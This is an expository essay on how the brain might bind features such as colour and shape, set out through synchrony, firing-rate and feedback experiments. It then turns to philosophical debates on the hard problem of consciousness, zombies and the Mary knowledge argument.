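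To test whether perception follows the same rule, they showed eight people screens full of small striped rings. Inside one rectangle, the contrast of the rings varied less than elsewhere, although the average contrast was the same. People had to say whether the rectangle was upright or on its side. The experiment combined five levels of contrast variation with five spacings. As predicted, people did worse when the contrasts inside the rectangle varied more and when the rings were further apart. A computer model of V1, with link strengths taken from recordings in macaques, synchronised most in the conditions where people did best. People also improved over eight days of training, and a version of the model whose links strengthened with use predicted the improvement.

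The model's synchrony predicted people's answers better than its firing rates did, but its advantage over the difference in firing rate between rectangle and background was modest, at about 1.4 times its standard error. Karimian and colleagues recorded no brain activity in this experiment and left the background out of the model, and they accept that a more sophisticated account using firing rates might do as well. Their results weaken the argument that gamma is too variable to group anything, but don't show how later cells would detect the synchrony. The results also concern the grouping of similar things, and a colour and a shape have no such similarity to synchronise their cells.

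Cells might also bind features by firing in a fixed sequence rather than all at once, as in the model described in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a cell for a vertical line sends an impulse that takes 4 milliseconds to reach a cell for the letter T and 7 to reach a third cell. If the T cell fires promptly and its own impulse takes 3 milliseconds to reach the third cell, both impulses arrive there together and make it fire. Its firing then indicates that the line is part of the T. Such circuits formed by themselves in a simulated network as it learned to recognise shapes. They make use of delays between cells that would disrupt synchrony. But the simulations didn't include scenes with several objects, which is where the binding problem arises.

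### Raised firing rates that spread through an object

Roelfsema proposes that the brain groups features by making the cells that respond to them fire faster. Suppose a viewer sees a red circle and a green square, and the cells for red, green, circles and squares all fire 30 times a second at first. She then looks for something red, and the rate of the cells for red rises to 45. Connections between cells pass the increase on to the cells for circles, while those for green and squares stay at 30. If the circle had been green and the square red, the cells for red and squares would have risen to 45 instead.

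The increase has to reach the right shape, and the brain probably relies heavily on location to direct it there. In early areas with small receptive fields, the cells responding to the red surface and those responding to the curved edge are active for the same part of the scene. The increase can also spread between neighbouring parts that line up, touch or have the same colour. These rules partly answer Shadlen and Movshon's complaint about synchrony, because they describe how the brain might work out what belongs together, not only how it marks the result.

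If the increase spreads step by step, distant parts of an object should join the group later. In monkeys following a curve, V1 activity rose after about 113 milliseconds near the start of the curve and about 240 milliseconds near its end. People likewise take longer to say whether two marks are on the same object in a line drawing if the marks are further apart or if the route between them passes through narrow parts. A model in which grouping spreads faster through wide regions than through narrow ones predicted their response times with a correlation of 0.76.

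Roelfsema also describes causal evidence from an experiment in which researchers switched off V1 in mice at different moments. Switching it off straight away left the mice nearly blind. When it was switched off just after the first response had passed through, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a plain grey background, but they could no longer pick out a patterned figure from a patterned background. So the later activity in V1 is necessary for separating a figure from its surroundings, at least in mice. The experiment didn't test whether this activity is necessary for joining colour to shape.

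One difficulty is that firing rates also rise for other reasons, such as high contrast. Roelfsema answers that attention changes the firing of some V1 cells a great deal and of others very little, so comparing them could distinguish the effects of grouping from those of contrast. V1 activity contains this information, but it is less certain that later areas use it in this way.

Another problem is that the scheme can mark only one flexible group at a time, whereas people who glance at a circle and a square seem to see both correctly. Roelfsema accepts this limit and supports it with evidence that people who have to follow several curves follow them one after another. Familiar combinations could still be available for the rest of the scene, because combination cells don't depend on the increase. The viewer might also process the circle and the square one after the other, too quickly for her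 to notice.

### Feedback to early visual cortex

Signals from the eye take roughly 100 milliseconds to pass through the visual areas. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, which researchers call recurrent processing. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations* describes how showing a second image just after the first can interrupt these returning signals. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used this method with brain recordings and scans, and found effects of recurrent processing in people's early visual cortex from around 100 milliseconds.

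Schönemann and colleagues tested whether people need this feedback to pair a colour with an orientation in a different place. They showed people a circle split by a narrow gap into an upper and a lower half. The upper half was plain red or green, and the lower half had black and white stripes tilted left or right. The display alternated between two pairings, for example red above left-tilted stripes and green above right-tilted stripes. Each colour and each tilt appeared equally often, so people could report the pairing only by working out which colour appeared with which tilt.

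In the first task, 120 people watched the display alternate ten times a second and then gradually slow down. They pressed a button when they could tell which tilt went with which colour. They responded most often at 4 to 5 alternations per second, and were then more than 75% correct. At about 7.5 alternations per second and above, when each pairing is on the screen for about 133 milliseconds or less, they were at chance (50%).

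Forty-five of these people then did a version of the task in a magnetoencephalography scanner, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Each person saw five speeds, chosen to range from easy to impossible for them. In one typical person, activity first peaked in V1 and V2 about 60 milliseconds after each change, then in V4 and a neighbouring area at about 85, and then in V1 and V2 again at about 115. Across the group, this second peak came at about 120 milliseconds and was largely over by 150. A statistical analysis tested which area's activity predicted the other's, and the results suggested that the second peak was at least partly due to signals coming back from V4.

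The timing of the second peak ranged from just under 100 milliseconds in some people to about 150 in others. For any one person, it varied by only about 5 milliseconds on average across display speeds. So if people need the recurrent response, each person should fail when the display changes before their own response is over. Someone whose response ends at 150 milliseconds should manage 6 alternations per second, where each pairing lasts 167 milliseconds, but not 7.5. The results fitted this prediction closely. In a curve fitted to everyone's data, accuracy fell to the range expected from guessing when the pairing lasted 7 milliseconds less than the response.

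In a control experiment, 11 of the same people saw the same displays but ignored them and watched for a slight dimming of the cross in the centre. Their second peak in V1 and V2 was on average 60% as large as when they were pairing colours with tilts. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference, since people were almost perfect at both tasks (98.6% for the cross and 97.5% for the pairings at the slowest speed). But because the control task drew attention to the cross, the larger response during pairing might come from attending to the colours and stripes rather than from combining them.

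Attention to colour was involved. In 37 of the 45 people, the second peak was larger for one colour, with about half favouring red and half green. This peak also grew over the first few alternations. Schönemann and colleagues suggest that people boosted every second display until the tilt paired with their chosen colour stood out, much as a strobe light can make a spinning wheel seem to stand still. That works only because the same pairings keep coming back. They say the recurrent response may supply a stable picture from which people can use attention to read off the pairing, rather than being the binding operation itself.

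There is good evidence that people fail to pair features in separate places when the display doesn't last long enough for a cycle of feedback to finish. That evidence is a close match in timing, and nobody interfered with the feedback to test its role. It is still unclear whether feedback helps people pair features in the same place. They can do this at 19 to 35 alternations per second, when each pattern disappears well before 120 milliseconds, so they can't need a complete cycle of feedback for each one. Feedback might still help by building up over many repetitions. The red circle's colour and shape are in the same place, so the limit of about 7.5 alternations per second for features in separate places doesn't apply to it directly.

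### Which proposals fit together, and how to test them

Attention, raised firing rates and feedback fit together well. In Roelfsema's view, attention to an object consists of raised firing in the brain, which spreads partly through feedback. Combination cells are compatible with all three, and could handle common pairings before any feedback arrives. Synchrony and raised firing rates compete more directly, since each is supposed to mark which features belong together. Even so, Karimian and colleagues suggest that synchrony might provide a rough first grouping that feedback then refines.

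Shadlen and Movshon proposed an experiment that could separate synchrony from raised firing. A monkey sees several overlapping arrows. One end of an arrow flashes, and the monkey has to look at the other end of that arrow while the experimenters record from two cells whose receptive fields are on the same arrow or on different ones. The curve-following experiment was similar, but here the most informative trials would be those on which the monkey makes a mistake. If it joins the wrong parts, the real mark of binding should match what the monkey saw rather than what was on the screen. The same could be done with colours and shapes, by recording from cells that respond to each while a monkey sometimes reports the wrong pairing.

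The mouse experiment could also be adapted to find out when binding depends on feedback. Experimenters could switch off the later part of the V1 response while an animal pairs colours with orientations, which would appear in the same place on some trials and in separate places on others. If combination cells are enough to bind features in the same place, the animal should do worse only when the features are in separate places. If the brain needs feedback in both cases, the animal should do worse on all the trials.

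The scanner study needs a simpler addition, a task in which people attend to the same alternating display but report only how often one colour, or one tilt, appeared. If the second peak in V1 and V2 were as large as in the pairing task, it would reflect attention to the display. A peak that was larger only when people had to combine the two features would be much stronger evidence that feedback to early visual cortex does some of the binding.

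## Why might explaining every brain function leave experience unexplained?

Suppose one of the proposals about binding is correct, and researchers can describe every step by which the viewer's brain pairs red with the circle and green with the square. They could then explain why she points at the circle when someone asks for the red thing, and why she would notice if the colours swapped. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that they would still not have explained why she has any experience of the circle, and that further discoveries of the same kind would not help.

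### Easy problems and the hard one

Chalmers's easy problems of consciousness are those of explaining how the brain performs some function, such as telling colours apart, combining information, reporting what is in view or controlling an action. Binding is a typical example. A function here is a causal role in producing behaviour, so a functional explanation is enough to solve these problems. "Easy" is relative. Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two, but scientists know what sort of answer they are looking for.

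Chalmers thinks a mechanism is enough to explain some things because of what the words for them mean. A gene, for example, is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepted the full account of how DNA does this, but still asked how DNA manages to be genetic material, would have misunderstood the word "gene". But someone who accepts the full account of how a viewer discriminates, combines and reports colours, and then asks why there is something it is like for the viewer to see them, doesn't seem to have misunderstood anything. Chalmers concludes that the concept of experience is not the concept of a function. Experience may still *have* functions. Seeing red may help people find ripe fruit, but explaining how the brain finds ripe fruit would not by itself explain why the search involves experience.

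Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, reduces the argument to two premises. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness, so no physical account can explain consciousness. To show that physicalism is false, Chalmers also needs the premise that whatever physics cannot explain is not physical. Many physicalists accept his conclusion about explanation but reject this further premise.

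One of Chalmers's examples in 1995 was a theory Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990. They suggested that synchronised firing at roughly 35 to 75 cycles a second was the basis of consciousness, partly because it might bind features together. Chalmers objected that they had assumed a link between binding and experience, and so could not explain it. *Consciousness science* lists the idea that consciousness is uniquely tied to a 40-cycle rhythm among those that experiments have since excluded, but Chalmers's objection would still apply if experiments had supported the theory.

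In a 2020 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 62.4% said the hard problem exists and 29.7% said it does not.

### What the chemistry of water explains

The philosopher Joseph Levine had raised a closely related problem earlier, in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). He argued that identifying an experience with a brain state leaves an explanatory gap, because the physical facts do not seem to explain why the experience feels as it does. Successful identifications elsewhere in science leave no such gap.

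In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine uses the boiling point of water as an example. Water molecules move at different speeds, and some fast ones near the surface escape their neighbours' attraction into the air. As the water heats up, the molecules move faster on average, and the pressure from escaping molecules rises. When it equals atmospheric pressure, large bubbles form inside the liquid and the water boils. Levine argues that someone who understood this in enough detail could not coherently imagine H2O failing to boil at 100°C at sea level while the rest of chemistry stayed the same.

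The viewer's experience of red seems different. The wavelengths that reach her cones and the cells that discriminate among them explain how she tells the circle from the square. Levine claims that they don't explain why the circle looks to her the way it does, rather than the way the square does. However much detail researchers add, it still seems coherent to imagine the same processes occurring with the other experience, or with no experience at all.

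Levine traces the difference to the concepts involved. People think of water as the stuff that plays a certain causal role: it is liquid at room temperature, and it freezes and boils at certain temperatures. Once chemists show how H2O does all this, they have nothing left to explain. Pain also has a causal role, since it warns of damage and makes people pull away. But the concept of pain also includes how it feels, and identifying the mechanism that plays the causal role does not explain the feeling.

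Explanations have to stop somewhere, so perhaps the link between brain states and experiences is a basic fact. Levine considers this possibility, noting that nobody derives the gravitational constant from deeper laws and that this doesn't seem to be a failure of physics. He replies that consciousness appears only in highly organised systems, and a physicalist should expect facts about such systems to follow from more basic ones. This gives physicalists a reason to want an explanation, but not dualists, who can say that nature includes basic laws linking brains to experiences.

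Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that nobody could deduce the facts about water from microphysics either, partly because ordinary words such as "water" have no explicit definition in physical terms. As Chalmers reports, he and Frank Jackson replied that such a deduction doesn't need an explicit definition. That seems right, at least for water, because people can recognise that a liquid that fills the lakes and boils at 100°C is water even if they can't define the word.

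The gap also makes it hard to know who else has experiences. Suppose human pain is the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever physical process goes with pain. Suppose also that some aliens behave just as people in pain do, but have a hydraulic nervous system with valves instead of C-fibres. Pain might be C-fibre firing alone, or the opening of these valves might be pain too. Levine sees no evidence that would decide between the two. If scientists could explain why C-fibre firing hurts, they would know which of its properties matter and could check whether the aliens have them.

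Levine does not conclude that physicalism is false. His argument allows that pain is a physical state, even if people can't understand how it could be one.

### From structure to more structure

Chalmers argues that no future physics could close the gap, and he does so in three steps. The first is that physicists describe the world in terms of structure and dynamics. Charge, for instance, enters physics as a quantity that affects how particles attract and repel one another. The second is that from facts of this kind one can deduce only more facts of this kind. A hurricane follows from the behaviour of air and water molecules, but a hurricane is itself a pattern of motion. The third is that facts about experience are not facts about structure and dynamics, because it seems that someone could know everything about what moves where, and what causes what, without knowing what red looks like.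 (The knowledge argument develops this last point.)

New theories in physics would not obviously help. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced unfamiliar structures and dynamics, but physicists still described the world in terms of structure and dynamics.

Experiences clearly have a structure, so the third step may seem wrong. Orange, for example, looks more like red than like green. Chalmers accepts this, but replies that these are similarities in how experiences feel, and that they differ in kind from the spatial and mathematical structures of physics. A brain could contain a set of states with exactly the same pattern of similarities as the colours, and whether any of them felt like anything would still be an open question.

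Chalmers's treatment of space raises a more technical objection, which comes from Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers and which Roelofs discusses in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*. Chalmers counts facts about space as structural, but he also defines spatial words by the experiences that spatial things cause. "The circle is to the left of the square" would then already be partly about experience, so one could trivially deduce a truth about consciousness from a structural truth. Roelofs argues that a small, well-motivated change to the premise avoids this. If so, the objection affects how Chalmers should word the argument rather than whether it works.

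The first step leaves open what charge is in itself, apart from what it does. Russellian monists hold that this underlying nature of physical things accounts for experience. Chalmers takes their view seriously, and it limits what he can conclude from his best-known argument.

### The zombie argument

Let P stand for all the physical truths about the universe, down to every particle, and let Q stand for some truth about experience, such as the truth that the viewer is having an experience of red. The simplest version of the argument has three premises:

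1. P and not-Q is conceivable.
2. If P and not-Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P and not-Q is possible, physicalism is false.

A zombie world is one in which P is true but nobody has any experience. It contains a physical duplicate of the viewer, whose cones and visual cortex do exactly what hers do. The duplicate points at the circle and says "red", but there is nothing it is like to be the duplicate. Chalmers claims only that there could have been such a world. He doesn't think zombies exist, and he thinks the actual laws of nature probably rule them out.

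Premise 3 is fairly uncontroversial, because physicalism requires the physical facts to determine all the others, as pixels determine the shapes in an image. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's metaphor, if a zombie world is possible, then after God had settled all the physical facts, he still had to do more to make people conscious.

Premises 1 and 2 depend on what "conceivable" means. People can conceive of impossible things by overlooking something. For example, someone may find it conceivable that 2,021 is prime until they notice that it is 43 × 47. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, therefore uses a stricter sense, in which a hypothesis is conceivable only if reasoning alone could never rule it out. He also points out that the argument doesn't need anything as strange as a zombie. We need only conceive of a physical duplicate whose experience differs slightly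 for a moment, such as one to whom a spot on the grey background looks a little darker.

### Can anyone really conceive of a zombie?

Some philosophers think the idea of a zombie contains a contradiction. If "conscious" just means having states that play certain roles in thought and behaviour, then the viewer's duplicate is conscious by definition. Chalmers replies that this view denies something obvious, and that many arguments for it assume what they are meant to prove. For example, some philosophers say there is no reason to believe in qualia because we can explain behaviour without them, but this follows only if behaviour is all there is to explain. However, Chalmers admits that his own starting point, that there is something more to explain, rests on a sort of observation rather than an argument. The zombie argument therefore gives little reason to change their mind to someone who reports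 no such observation.

Others suggest that the idea of a zombie contains a hidden contradiction, which better reasoning or new discoveries would reveal, just as factoring 2,021 into 43 × 47 shows that it isn't prime. Chalmers answers that such a contradiction would require a conceptual link between physical descriptions and experience. He says the only plausible candidate is the view that experience is a function, which he has already rejected. Premise 1 is therefore only as secure as the argument from structure and dynamics.

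Other objections concern what zombies say. The duplicate says "I know what red looks like" just as the viewer does. Robert Kirk put forward an early version of the zombie argument in 1974 but later turned against it. In *Zombies and Consciousness*, he calls the idea of zombies a major source of confusion. He worries that if zombies are coherent, people could not know that they aren't zombies. Chalmers thinks that a proper account of how people know their own experiences removes the worry, because the viewer has her experience as evidence and the duplicate does not. But if physical causes are enough to produce the duplicate's words, they are enough to produce the viewer's too. Her experience then isn't needed to explain why she says she has it, which is hard to believe.

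John Perry argues that people find zombies conceivable only if they already think that experience causes nothing. This is too strong, because a dualist who thinks that experiences move the body can still imagine a physically identical world in which the same movements happen without the experiences that cause them in ours.

Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* describes beings who are physically just like people but feel pleasure where people feel pain. A knife wound gives them great pleasure, and the pleasure makes them scream and run away. Such beings seem nonsensical, but if function and experience are separate, they should be as conceivable as zombies. Evolution doesn't explain why people aren't like this, because natural selection favours creatures that avoid damage, whatever feeling makes them do so. One response is that it was a mistake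 to separate function from experience. Another is that we also need to explain why feelings and behaviour fit together so well. Either way, many people intuitively accept zombies but reject these beings, even though the same reasoning supports both, so it is risky to rest premise 1 on intuition alone.

### Necessary truths that people have to discover

Many physicalists accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. They appeal to Kripke's work on statements such as "water is H2O". Chemists had to discover that this is true, and one can conceive of its turning out false. But since it is true, Kripke argued, there is no possible world in which water is anything else. Philosophers call such truths a posteriori necessities. If "pain is a certain brain state" is another of them, then pain and the brain state are one thing under two concepts, and zombies are conceivable but impossible. (Kripke himself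 did not think that this worked for pain.)

Chalmers replies using two-dimensional semantics, a method of assessing a statement at a possible world in two ways. Suppose the clear liquid in a possible world's lakes and rivers is not H2O but a different compound, XYZ. We can treat this as a hypothesis about our own world. If chemists found that our lakes contain XYZ, they should conclude that water is not H2O. We can also treat it as an alternative to our world. Since water in our world is H2O, the liquid in the alternative world's lakes is not water, though it resembles it.

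| Statement | World | If it turned out to be our world | As an alternative to our world |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water is not H2O" | XYZ fills the lakes | true | false |
| "Heat is not molecular motion" | Something else causes sensations of heat | true | false |
| "Nobody is in pain" | Nothing feels painful | true | true |

Someone who conceives that water is not H2O is therefore conceiving of something possible, and only misdescribes it. Chalmers generalises this to anything conceivable in his strict sense, arguing that some possible world would make it true if that world turned out to be ours. So some possible world would make P and not-Q true in this way. The same reasoning would not show that water could have been something else, because a substance can resemble water without being water. But anything that feels like pain is pain, so a world that lacks experience when we treat it as our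 own also lacks experience when we treat it as an alternative.

The physical half of the statement leaves a loophole. "Mass" may refer to whatever property resists acceleration and otherwise plays the role of mass in our world. In the zombie world, a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might play that role. That world would then match ours in structure but not in its underlying properties, and in our world those properties might give rise to experience, as Russellian monism holds. Chalmers therefore concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true, and he allows that Russellian monism is arguably a form of physicalism.

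In his later article, Levine rejects the assumption that clear thinking reveals what is possible. He argues that even a perfectly clear idea may describe something that could never happen. In his view, the contrast between pain and water shows that people cannot explain pain in physical terms, but it doesn't show what pain is.

Chalmers objects that physicalists who identify experiences with brain states need a kind of necessity that exists nowhere else. From a complete physical description of the world, someone could deduce that water is H2O, but not that a brain state is an experience of red, so physicalists have to treat that identity as a basic principle. Elsewhere in science, basic principles are laws of nature, which connect distinct things. He thinks physicalists call this one an identity largely to save their theory.

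Physicalists do have an independent reason to identify experience with a physical process, though: experience must be physical if it helps to cause actions such as pointing. Papineau notes in *The Problem of Consciousness* that this argument rests on a fairly recent discovery. Scientists were open to the idea of special mental forces until the mid-twentieth century, when a detailed understanding of the electrochemistry of neurons convinced most of them that there were none. So it is unfair to say that physicalists assert the identity only to save their theory. But Chalmers is right that those who accept the identity as basic give up on explaining experience the way chemists explain water. Some physicalists try to explain why this case is special by examining how people form concepts of their own experiences.

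### The comparison with life

Many researchers expect the hard problem to disappear, as an older problem about life did. According to FirstPrinciples' *The puzzle of Consciousness*, people in the nineteenth century wondered whether living things contained a vital force. Scientists instead came to see life as a cluster of properties, such as metabolism and reproduction. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1996 that a vitalist might have wrongly insisted that a "hard problem" of life would remain after biologists had explained all these properties.

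Chalmers replies that vitalists hardly ever thought that explaining life's functions would leave life itself unexplained. They doubted that physical mechanisms could make an organism grow, adapt and reproduce, and the doubt disappeared when biologists found mechanisms that did. The philosopher C. D. Broad, writing in 1925, was a vitalist who also thought that physics could not account for experience. He held that being alive means behaving in certain ways, so he too thought that explaining an organism's behaviour would explain life, but he did not think it would explain consciousness.

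The comparison therefore helps only people who already believe that experience consists of functions. It is a good warning against underestimating mechanisms, as Broad did with life, but Chalmers avoids that mistake by granting that mechanisms may perform every brain function.

### Explaining the properties of experience

The neuroscientist Anil Seth hopes to make the hard problem fade without first settling whether experience is a function. Technology Networks' *Beast Machines and Hallucination Networks* reports that he proposes to work on what he calls the real problem, which is to explain, predict and control the properties of consciousness in terms of mechanisms in the brain and body. According to *Anil Seth’s theory of consciousness* (2021), a blogger's account of Seth's book *Being You*, this differs from the hard problem because Seth takes for granted that experience exists and asks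 why a given experience is the way it is. In the viewer's case, he might ask why red looks more like orange than like green, or why the circle still looks red under a lamp.

Seth looks for answers in predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they fail. On his view, people perceive the brain's best guess about those causes. This suggests an answer to the question about the lamp. The brain may be guessing the colour of the surface, which hasn't changed, rather than measuring the light. Lundh (2026), reviewing *Being You*, praises Seth for staying close to what experience is like but objects that he tries to reduce every aspect of it to predictive processing.

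In 1995, Chalmers had already called work on the structure of experience worthwhile but limited, because it takes the existence of experience for granted. Seth agrees that it does, but he expects that as explanations of the properties of experience improve, the question of why there is any experience will dissolve, as the question about the vital force did. No result so far confirms this prediction. A loss of interest in the question wouldn't be enough to confirm it, since people can stop asking a question without having answered it. Seth would need to show that explaining those properties reveals some mistake in the question.

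### How the field judges its own progress

Seth, Axel Cleeremans and Liad Mudrik write in *Consciousness science* that the field has reached an "uneasy stasis". Some basic facts are secure. For example, the cortex and thalamus are heavily involved in consciousness, while the cerebellum is not, despite having many more neurons. But experiments rarely eliminate theories. The paper cites a review in which only 15% of experiments challenged a theory. Researchers had designed only 35% of the experiments in advance to test a theory's predictions, and only 7% tested more than one theory.

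An updated database of 511 experiments up to mid-2025 shows the same tendency. In it, 239 experiments support global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and 56 count against it. Integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a certain kind of integrated causal structure, has 125 in favour and 10 against. The two theories disagree about which brain regions matter most, so these totals are better evidence of how researchers choose and interpret their experiments than of which theory is true.

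Supporters of these two theories have since worked together to design experiments that test them against each other. The first results did not fully match either theory's predictions. The experiments also didn't directly test the core of either theory, partly because the theories start from different assumptions and may be meant to explain different things.

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth suggest that the field may be paying too little attention to why being conscious feels like anything at all. Researchers have mostly studied what consciousness does, and have compared conscious with unconscious processing more often than one experience with another. They recommend more work on felt qualities, including studies of the similarities between experiences. They expect this work to clarify what each theory has to explain and so sharpen the differences between theories.

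## Does someone who knows all the physics of colour learn a fact on first seeing red?

Chalmers relied on the claim that someone could know everything about what moves where, and what causes what, without knowing what red looks like. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson had given the best-known defence of this claim in 1982, with a story about Mary, a scientist who has only ever seen black, white and grey. He argued that Mary could know every physical fact about colour vision and still lack a fact about experience, so physicalism is false. This is called the knowledge argument. Most philosophers reject it but disagree about which step is wrong, and Jackson himself has rejected it since the late 1990s.

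### An archangel, a deaf scientist and Mary

The idea is older than Jackson's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the knowledge argument, C. D. Broad in 1925 imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out what ammonia would do to the lining of the human nose and the nerves behind it, but Broad thought it couldn't know what ammonia smells like unless someone told it or it had smelled some. In 1982 Howard Robinson described a deaf scientist who knows everything about the physical processes of hearing but not what it is like to hear.

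*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) begins with Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and asks him to sort them again, he makes the same two groups. He says the two groups look as different to him as yellow and blue. Scientists could learn everything about his cones and his brain and still wonder what his extra colour looks like. If surgeons learned to give everyone eyes and brains like Fred's, people would expect to find out what it looks like.

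Jackson makes the same point with ordinary colours by imagining Mary, who lives in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical information about what happens when people see tomatoes or the sky, including how certain wavelengths of light lead someone to say the sky is blue. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thinks she obviously learns something about the world and about people's experience of it.

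According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Mary's story is better than Broad's because Mary leaves her room. A physicalist can simply deny that Broad's archangel would be ignorant of the smell, and then neither side has anything more to say. But anyone who thinks that Mary already knew what red looks like has to explain why she seems to find out when she leaves. In a 2022 survey of non-philosophers, 82% said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red, which shows that the intuition is common but not that it is right.

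### What the argument needs

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument like this:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, because she learns something about them when she leaves.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

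"Physical" here covers completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal and functional facts that follow from them.

The argument is about other people because a physicalist can easily accept that Mary learns something about herself. She had never experienced red, so there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to know. But the people she studied had been seeing red all along, and Jackson claims she now realises their experiences had a feature she had missed.

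He also denies that her problem was a lack of logic or imagination. When she sees the tomato, she won't think she could have worked out what seeing red is like by reasoning more carefully. It also doesn't matter whether she could have imagined red, because if physicalism were true, she would already have known what seeing it was like.

The argument could support the conclusion that Mary lacked some knowledge about colour vision, or the stronger conclusion that she lacked knowledge of a non-physical fact. Only the stronger conclusion contradicts physicalism, and it doesn't follow automatically from the weaker one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice, and who has forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he finds out where he is, he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say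 he already knew the fact in another way. The most popular physicalist reply to Jackson is that Mary, too, learns an old fact under a new concept. Other physicalists deny that she learns any fact, or that she learns anything at all.

### Would Mary already know?

Daniel Dennett thinks that Mary would learn nothing. In 1991 he imagined someone trying to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. He argues that she would notice the trick, because she knows that bananas are yellow and exactly how yellow and blue things affect people. For example, she could scan her own brain and find that its activity matches that of people looking at something blue. Dennett thinks that nobody can imagine knowing all the physical facts, so people imagine someone who merely knows a great deal and would of course be surprised. Gertler (2005) reports in *The Knowledge Argument*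 that defenders of the argument reply that people only need to understand what kind of facts Mary knows, not run through every one.

But Mary could notice the trick and still learn something. To use the scanner, she has to see the banana and then work out which colour experience she is having. Gertler points out that she could do the same inside the room if a drug gave her an experience of red. But having a colour experience and identifying it this way is equivalent to leaving the room. Jackson denies only that she could know what the experience is like from her physical knowledge alone.

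Dennett's later essay *What RoboMary Knows* avoids this problem. RoboMary is a robot with black-and-white cameras, though the rest of her hardware can handle colour. She uses her complete knowledge of robots like herself to work out what state a red tomato would put her in, then puts herself in that state. When she gets colour cameras, nothing surprises her. This is a better case than the banana because she knows what red is like before she sees anything red. But it is doubtful that she *deduced* this, since she also had to change herself. Even Jackson, in his later work, agrees that false memory traces would be enough for someone to know what seeing red is like. So people don't need to see red to know what it is like, but that doesn't show they could find out by reasoning from physics.

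Daniel Stoljar objects more cautiously that Mary knows physical facts nobody else has discovered, and that some of them might allow her to deduce what red is like. Tom McClelland develops this objection into a dilemma. The knowledge argument fails unless there is a good reason to think that physical facts could never reveal what red is like, but such a reason would refute physicalism by itself, making the story about Mary unnecessary.

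Chalmers argues that from structure and dynamics one can deduce only more structure and dynamics. To conclude that physics cannot fully explain experience, he also needs the premise that experience is something more, and he supports this premise partly by appealing to someone in Mary's position. His argument is therefore less independent of the argument based on Mary than it looks.

### Does she gain only abilities?

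Many physicalists accept that Mary gains something important but deny that it is knowledge of a fact. Laurence Nemirow suggested in 1980 that she gains know-how, and David Lewis developed the idea. Lewis's *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. People can learn what it tastes like by eating it, but not from any amount of chemistry. Lewis thinks that tasting it gives someone abilities such as recognising the taste, imagining it and predicting whether he would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (1988) lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

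For Lewis, gaining information means ruling out possibilities. If tasting Vegemite gave people information that science could not, there would have to be two possibilities that were physically the same but differed in how Vegemite tastes. A physicalist can't accept that. But a physicalist can accept that tasting Vegemite gives people new abilities, because nobody expects lessons to provide those. Gertler gives the example of hitting a curve ball, which takes more than knowing all the facts.

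Lewis also describes a machine with two parts. One part stores what people tell it and reasons about it. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. If someone tells the machine exactly which squares of an eight-by-eight grid are black, it can answer any question about the pattern, but it has no template, because it makes templates only from patterns it has been shown. When someone shows it the grid, it makes a template and can then recognise the pattern. It has gained an ability without gaining information, and Lewis suggests that people may be rather like this. The example shows that a complete description can leave something to be gained from exposure, but it doesn't establish that Mary gains only such an ability.

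Jackson replied that Mary can have doubts that are not about her abilities. Suppose she once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. She sees the tomato, thinks she now knows what other people's experiences are like, and then wonders whether she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so she must be wondering whether she has learned a fact about other people. Lewis could answer that she is wondering whether other people are in the same state as she is, which she could have asked and settled in physical terms before her release, but that doesn't seem to be her worry.

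A bigger problem is that people can tell apart many more shades of colour side by side than they can remember. Suppose the tomato is a particular shade, red17, and that a minute later Mary couldn't tell red17 from red16 or red18. While she is looking at the tomato, she seems to know what it is like to see red17, even though she lacks the ability to recognise the shade later, remember it, or imagine it rather than one of its neighbours.

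It also seems possible to have the ability to imagine a colour without knowing what it is like to see it. Earl Conee describes Martha, who is very good at visualising shades that lie between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like to see it.

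A defender of Lewis might say that the relevant ability is only to think of an experience as "this" while having it, which doesn't require memory. Michael Tye rejected this version. If Mary is distracted when she first sees something red, she has this ability but doesn't use it, so she doesn't yet know what red is like. If she is paying attention, she can learn that *this* is an experience of red, which looks like learning a fact.

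Gertler also argues that even if some ability always accompanied the knowledge, the two would not be the same thing. Mary can recognise experiences of red *because* she knows what they are like, and if the knowledge explains the ability, it can't be the ability. Brian Loar points out that Mary can also use what she learns as a premise in reasoning, as in "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that". It is hard to see how an ability could be a premise.

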